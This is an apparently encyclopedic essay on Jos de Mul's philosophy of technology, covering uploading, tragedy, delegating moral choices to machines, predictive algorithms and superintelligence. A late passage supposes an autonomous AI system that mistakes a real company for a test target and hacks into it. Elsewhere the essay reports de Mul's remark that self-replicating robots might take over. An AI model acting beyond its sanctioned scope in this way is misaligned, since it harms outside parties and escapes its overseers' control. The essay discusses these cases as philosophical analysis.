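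Moravec regards the mind as a product of matter, so it may seem odd to accuse him of dualism. In a note to the 2001 essay, de Mul suggests that Descartes's separation of mind and body was more a scientific programme than a doctrine about what exists, and that uploading would provisionally carry it out. By 2014 he is more critical. He draws on the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who argue that brain researchers have given up the soul but now credit the brain with everything Descartes credited to the mind. These researchers write that the brain sees, interprets and decides. Bennett and Hacker call this a confusion of part and whole, because the person sees, not the brain. De Mul finds the same "structural dualism" in the idea of downloading a mind, which treats the body as a container for what really matters.

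This argument against Moravec is incomplete. Moravec puts the simulated brain into a robot, so there is again a whole that might do the seeing. De Mul cannot reply that machines could never be alive, because he expects artificial forms of life himself. His disagreement with Moravec has to be about whether a person can move from one body to another, and his own example of telepresence helps him. The engineer sees and hears what is on the sea floor, but she has not moved there, because the body that keeps her alive and gets stiff is still in the chair. Moravec's copies raise another difficulty. He admits that duplicates of one mind would gradually become different people. At the moment of copying, each has an equal claim to be the original, but the patient on the operating table cannot be all of them.

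### Interpretation in cells and machines

De Mul proposes to extend hermeneutics to cells and machines. In his account of cells, he draws on the British physiologist Denis Noble and opposes the kind of gene determinism that Richard Dawkins made popular in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Noble describes DNA as a database from which an organism takes what it needs to make the right proteins in the right places. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry almost the same DNA but use different parts of it, and chemical marks on the DNA help to determine which. Larger structures such as tissues and organs thus constrain what molecules do, which Noble calls downward causation. He compares genes to the pipes of a church organ, which produce music only when something plays them. De Mul extends the comparison by speaking of organs and organisms that interpret their "genetic scores".

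Noble's evidence counts strongly against the belief that each gene has one fixed effect, but less against Dawkins's central claim about what natural selection preserves. A gene whose effects depend on the whole organism can still be the thing that gets copied.

In his chapter for Damböck and Lessing, de Mul explains more exactly what he means by interpretation by distinguishing three sides of any sign. His example is a weather forecast in a newspaper. Syntax is the arrangement of the letters. Pragmatics is the forecast's effect on the reader, who takes an umbrella. Semantics is what the forecast means, which she understands only if she knows what "rain" and "tomorrow" refer to. A thermometer only registers the temperature, but a thermostat also switches the heating on, so it has a pragmatic side without any grasp of meaning. In *The Living Sign*, a comment on Noble's work, de Mul blames the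 errors of gene-centred biology largely on a purely syntactic concept of information from the engineer Claude Shannon, who measured information without regard to its meaning.

Claims that living things interpret can also go too far. The biologist Anton Markoš holds that even single cells interpret. Marcello Barbieri, an embryologist, objects that a cell only needs to code and decode to make proteins, and de Mul admits that Barbieri has a point. Given this concession, the "genetic score" is best taken as a metaphor for the pragmatic side, since a liver uses its DNA selectively but does not read it as a pianist reads Schubert.

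In 2014 de Mul sketched a similar ascent for machines. He put the computers of the time at the level of syntax and the more complex robots at the level of pragmatics. He suggested that machines might later reach semantics, and after that perhaps kinds of interpretation that no human could follow. The division between computers and robots is weak, because by the standard he later applied to the thermostat, any computer that controls a heating system already interprets pragmatically. Whether a device does so depends on what it is connected to.

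The problem is deeper at the top of the scale, because Dilthey's principle made understanding depend on a shared life. De Mul can understand his dog because both get hungry and tired and like to play. A machine that has no boundary to maintain and nothing to lose may share none of this, however well it talks. De Mul answers that organic and artificial life form one continuous chain, and that people who work through robots are already helping to make its next links. He concludes that they should be able to understand the new beings up to a point. This hope is reasonable for beings that develop out of humans, but much weaker for machines that engineers build from scratch.

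### From "artificial by nature" to "natural by artifice"

In the last part of his 2014 chapter, de Mul inverts each of Plessner's laws to describe what the convergence of biotechnology, information technology, nanotechnology, neuroscience, robotics and AI may bring. Plessner called humans artificial by nature, and de Mul says later forms of life will increasingly be "natural by artifice". His examples come from synthetic biology, where researchers redesign the chemical pathways of cells, transplant whole genomes, assemble organisms from standard pieces of DNA called BioBricks, and add new letters to DNA's four-letter alphabet. An organism made this way is designed, but it grows, feeds and reproduces like any other. De Mul expects an "unnatural selection of artificial elements" to increasingly replace natural selection.

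De Mul does not condemn this as unnatural, and Plessner's law gives him no reason to. It is less certain whether this amounts to a reversal. Farmers have bred wheat and cattle for thousands of years, and de Mul mentions breeding as an earlier addition to natural selection. But breeders had to choose among the variations that appeared, whereas a designer can write a genetic sequence that has never existed. She still needs a living cell, which she did not invent, to make the sequence work.

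Mediated immediacy becomes "immediate mediality". Unlike a carpenter, who can put down her hammer and look at it, a person with an implant may stop noticing that a device mediates her experience, even though she would not have that experience without it.

The utopian standpoint gives way to a tragic one. Every species dies out sooner or later, and humans may be the first to create their own successors, partly by choice and partly because they cannot help remaking themselves. Transhumanists hope this will end the discontents of human life. De Mul thinks the distance from oneself that causes these discontents may well increase when people have several bodies and can redesign their moods. Technology may then overcome the human form of life without overcoming its alienation. He offers this only as a possibility, in keeping with his argument against Plessner that nobody can deduce in advance what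 a later form of life will be like.

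## Control, responsibility and artificial intelligence

### Tragedy and technology

The tragic standpoint at the end of de Mul's 2014 chapter goes back to his book *De domesticatie van het noodlot* (2006), which Bibi van den Berg translated into English as *Destiny Domesticated* (2014). In the book, de Mul describes three ways people in the West have tried to tame fate. The Greeks affirmed it heroically, Christians humbly accepted it as God's providence, and modern societies have tried to abolish it through technology. He argues that technology has brought fate back, because people cannot fully control technology either.

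In the prologue to *De domesticatie van het noodlot* (revised edition, 2025), de Mul calls an event tragic if it ends in catastrophe and the person it strikes has helped to bring it about by a free choice. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which almost any fatal accident is tragic. One of his examples is a father who has time to save only one of his two children from a burning house. If he refuses to choose, he loses both, so he will carry guilt whatever he does. Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father, but de Mul still counts him as guilty because he could have left the man alive.

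His model for technology is *Prometheus Bound*, a play traditionally attributed to Aeschylus. The Titan Prometheus has stolen fire and technical knowledge from the gods and given them to humans, and Zeus has the smith god Hephaestus chain him to a rock. In his English essay *Prometheus Unbound*, which also discusses the play, de Mul points out the irony that Prometheus is chained by the technical arts he is so proud of. The leader of the chorus compares him to a bad doctor who has fallen ill and cannot find his own cure. People, too, become dependent on the tools that freed them. Prometheus also claims to have stopped humans from foreseeing their deaths by giving them "blind hopes". De Mul thinks this gift has a drawback, since people with such limited foresight can't grasp all the consequences of what they do, and finitude therefore affects engineers as much as historians.

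De Mul adds a modern cause in the last part of *Prometheus Unbound*. Scientists find laws, engineers apply them, and economic competition funds the work and puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. Everyone involved acts rationally, but nobody has chosen the result. He warns against taking talk of autonomous technology too literally as long as people design and use it, though he thinks artificial intelligence makes such talk "increasingly less metaphorical".

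In *Tragedies of Technology*, Grossarth and Grunwald (2026) give an example on a smaller scale. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that nobody could force open from outside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out, and the door kept the captain from getting back in while the co-pilot flew the plane into the French Alps. Grossarth and Grunwald call a technology tragic when people expected it to improve life greatly and it brings about the opposite, but stress that tragedy exists only from somebody's perspective. De Mul holds instead that the tragic side of life can be fully at work without anyone noticing it.

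He also believes that people are beginning to notice it again. Romele (2015) notes in his review, *Jos de Mul, Destiny Domesticated*, that de Mul's position in the book is opposed to that of the critic George Steiner, who had declared tragedy dead as a genre and as a view of the world. Carvalho (2025), in *Taming the Tragic*, agrees with de Mul that technological disasters are tragic, but argues that people today cannot recognise this. Investigators trace a disaster to a faulty part or a missing rule, the victims' families receive money, and the public expects the next version to be safer. For Carvalho, an event is tragic only if it is final and no later progress makes up for it. He also adopts the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that people can now produce far more than they can imagine or feel. A motorist may know that her exhaust gases warm the climate without feeling that she has done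 anything wrong.

De Mul's foreword, evidently written in 2014, discusses a case that tests both views. On 17 July of that year, a missile brought down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. De Mul thought that pro-Russian separatists had probably mistaken it for a military plane. He recommends two responses to such events. One is Aristotle's prudence, which means learning to avoid the risks that led to the disaster. The other, from Nietzsche, is to give suffering a form, as the Dutch did when they received the bodies with great ceremony at Eindhoven airport. The Dutch mourned an irreparable loss while also looking for mistakes to correct, which is hard to reconcile with Carvalho's view. But their mourning doesn't show that they saw the disaster as a tragedy of technology, which de Mul's thesis requires.

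The same case shows a weakness in De Mul's tragic view of responsibility, which can explain how several free choices add up to a disaster nobody wanted, but cannot by itself establish whose choice mattered most. He asks whether Ukraine was also guilty for calling its airspace safe, the airline for using it, and NATO for expanding eastwards. In 2022, however, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder, and held that mistaking the plane for a military one would not excuse them.

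De Mul does not conclude that people should therefore do less. Paul Frissen, a Dutch writer on government, drew on the theme of tragedy to argue that doing nothing is always an option. De Mul answers that tragedy taught Europeans that fate can strike anyone, and that this lesson gave them their idea of solidarity and, with it, the welfare state. He likewise argues that it would be a "tragic illusion" to think people could fully steer the progress of technology, let alone stop it, but that they still have to make choices and answer for them.

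Tragic humanism is a fitting name for De Mul's view that humans remain responsible for powers they will never master. Erasmus University Rotterdam lists his 2023 essay on the storm that rages over the earth with the subtitle "Tragisch humanisme, of: de menselijke verantwoordelijkheid" ("Tragic humanism, or: human responsibility"). But De Mul may underrate what humans can stop. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and because the treaty applied to competing firms alike, no firm had to ruin itself by holding back alone.

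### Handing moral choices to machines

The last chapter of the Dutch book is called "Noodlottige machines?" ("Fateful machines?"). De Mul returned to its subject four years later in *Moral Machines* (2010), where he distinguishes three stages in delegating moral agency. First, designers build moral values and norms into an artefact. Then people let a machine choose the moral means, and finally they let it choose the goals as well.

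Road traffic offers an example of each stage. At the first, a speed bump makes drivers slow down whether or not they care about the children in the street. The French sociologist Bruno Latour called such an influence a script. FutureLearn's *How can you design moral technology?* explains that an object can prescribe what people do, much as a film script does. A car with automatic emergency braking belongs to the second stage. The driver wants to avoid hitting anyone, and the car determines when and how hard to brake. An example of the third stage would be a computer system that ran a city's traffic and set the goals of the traffic rules itself, including how much delay is acceptable to prevent one death.

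An observer can't always tell the stages apart by watching the machine. *Artificial moral agents* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a ladybird and either sucks it up or goes round it. If the designers programmed it to avoid insects, they made the moral choice, but if they told it only to do as little harm as possible, it has to work out how. It might steer round the ladybird in both cases, so the stage depends on whether the designers or the machine decided that it should.

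De Mul claims that delegation need not undermine people's moral autonomy and may even enhance it. The Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis had argued for some delegation because ordinary life would become impossible if people had to reflect morally on every lamp they leave on and every minute they spend in the shower. He proposed that people moralise technology instead of one another. Delegation can also help people overcome weakness of will. A driver who wants to keep to the speed limit but drifts above it when tired governs herself better with a limiter she has chosen to switch on.

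The speed bump is a harder case because it is imposed without the driver's consent. Delft Design for Values' *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes autonomy as agency, the ability to make intentional decisions and control one's actions, from autonomy as political freedom. The limiter strengthens the driver's agency without reducing her political freedom, whereas the bump restricts everybody, and whether it is compatible with their freedom depends on whether they have a say in where the council puts it. Verbeek (2016) admits that steering people through technology brings to mind Orwell's Big Brother. He adds that designers cannot simply decide a product's effect, because it also depends on how people use the product.

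The third stage seems much harder to defend, since a person who hands over her goals no longer appears to govern herself. A defender of delegation could reply that people already hand over their goals. A patient may ask a doctor she trusts to decide what is best, including whether comfort matters more than a few extra months of life. She still governs herself if she chose the doctor, knows what she is entrusting to him and can take the decision back.

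But to take it back, she needs her own standards for judging what he does. After twenty years under the traffic system, the city's residents may find its balance of delays and deaths normal because they remember no other. They would still have the right to switch it off, but they might no longer see any reason to. De Mul's claim is therefore sound for values and means that people endorse, but for goals it holds only as long as people keep practising the judgement they have delegated.

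### Prediction and self-understanding

Machines can also change people's goals when nobody has delegated any to them. *Remote control* (De Mul and van den Berg, 2011) discusses human autonomy in an age of "computer-mediated agency". It appeared as a chapter in a book on law and autonomic computing, or computer systems that manage themselves. A television's remote control carries out a decision its user has already made, but a heating system that learns when residents usually come home acts before they decide anything. The residents may then start to arrange their evenings around it.

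Responsibility becomes harder to assign in such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, technologies affect both what people decide and how they decide. Search engines, for instance, influence what users see by ranking results. Someone who picks a surgeon from the first page of results makes her own choice, but from options the search engine put there.

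The title of de Mul's 2023 chapter on predictive algorithms, "Metaphors we nudge by", refers to both George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and the idea of a nudge. Lakoff and Johnson argued that metaphors shape how people think and act, and a nudge steers people's choices without forbidding anything. A person who thinks of herself as a database, as in the title of de Mul's 2022 essay, may be more willing to believe what an algorithm predicts about her.

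Suppose a music service predicts from a student's listening during a bad winter that she likes sad songs. It plays her more of them, she listens, and the new data confirm the prediction. By summer she may describe herself as a melancholy person. In Dilthey's account people learn who they are from what they have expressed, as the surgeon did from her old letters. The student learns it from a profile that a company computed by comparing her with strangers. She never sees this profile, so she can't reconsider it as the surgeon could reconsider her letters. If the service showed it to her as one possible reading, she might recognise the bad winter in it and dispute the rest. The prediction would then help her understand herself, much as de Mul hopes delegation can strengthen autonomy.

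### Superintelligence and the swarm mind

De Mul took a broader view of the future in an undated interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam (the university filed its illustration in June 2018). He recalled that Plato feared writing as a dead memory, and said that people now fear computers in the same way, although both are extensions of ourselves. He thought it reasonable to fear that robots could become autonomous. Self-replicating robots might even take over, he said, but they would remain intellectually inferior for a long time. In his view, robots at the time could perhaps win at chess, but they had trouble with stairs and faces. He found this unsurprising, since the human brain has billions of neurons and researchers had not yet simulated even the nervous system of a roundworm.

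If superintelligence comes, de Mul expects it to combine human and artificial minds. He sees the beginnings of a "swarm mind" in online shops that suggest books based on what other buyers chose, and expects brain implants to take it further. He is not against it, because he believes people need to pool their intelligence to deal with problems as complex as environmental ones, but he objects to the way Google and Facebook use it to sell people things they don't need. He wants the system to promote equality, and recommends the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's proposal that Google should pay users for their likes.

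The interview also contains the claim that experiments with robots have proven that consciousness is not attached to its biological body. That claim is hard to reconcile with de Mul's criticism of Moravec, and the example of telepresence does not support it. Book recommendations are also weak evidence of a shared mind, because they pool people's purchases, not their experiences.

His remarks on what machines cannot do have dated badly. Apple was already selling a phone that recognised its owner's face in 2017, and by 2020 Boston Dynamics was selling Spot, a four-legged robot that climbs stairs. Machines also improved quickly at intellectual work. In 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. De Mul mistakenly measured progress by how well researchers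 could simulate a brain, but engineers built these systems without first simulating a roundworm.

His worry about autonomy has held up better, since companies now sell AI systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Such a system can escape human control without being cleverer than people. Suppose engineers test how well one can hack into a simulated company, but accidentally connect the test to the internet. If the system mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, it may break in although nobody wanted it to. This combination of human error and a machine that carries on despite it fits *Destiny Domesticated* better than the interview, in which de Mul stressed how limited machines were.

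The forecast of a combined mind is harder to judge. If it means only that people and machines work together, it has largely come true. Many programmers now write software with an AI model. But the strongest results do not always need a partnership. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and beat one of the best chess programs of the time. Neither case involves the shared consciousness that de Mul's comparison with bees and termites suggests. His demand for equality is a political aim, so events cannot refute it, but it has become more pressing. The largest American technology companies together now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI, and few others can afford to compete.

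Few public remarks by de Mul on AI since 2023 are easy to find. The 2025 edition of his book on fate keeps the 2014 foreword, which does not mention AI. His main later statement is *Welkom in het Symbioceen* ("Welcome to the Symbiocene", 2024), on how nature, culture and technology are intertwined. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Carefully Reckless with Jos De Mul* (2024), he argues there that people can understand their growing dependence on AI only if they accept that they are intertwined with their environment. He thinks people will keep trying everything and failing at some of it, but hopes that a sense of connection can teach them a "careful recklessness".

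This is a gentler version of the tragic view that replaces the struggle against fate with cooperation. It suits ecology better than AI. A tree and the fungus on its roots can depend on each other without a third party owning either, whereas someone who depends on a commercial AI system also depends on the company that owns it.
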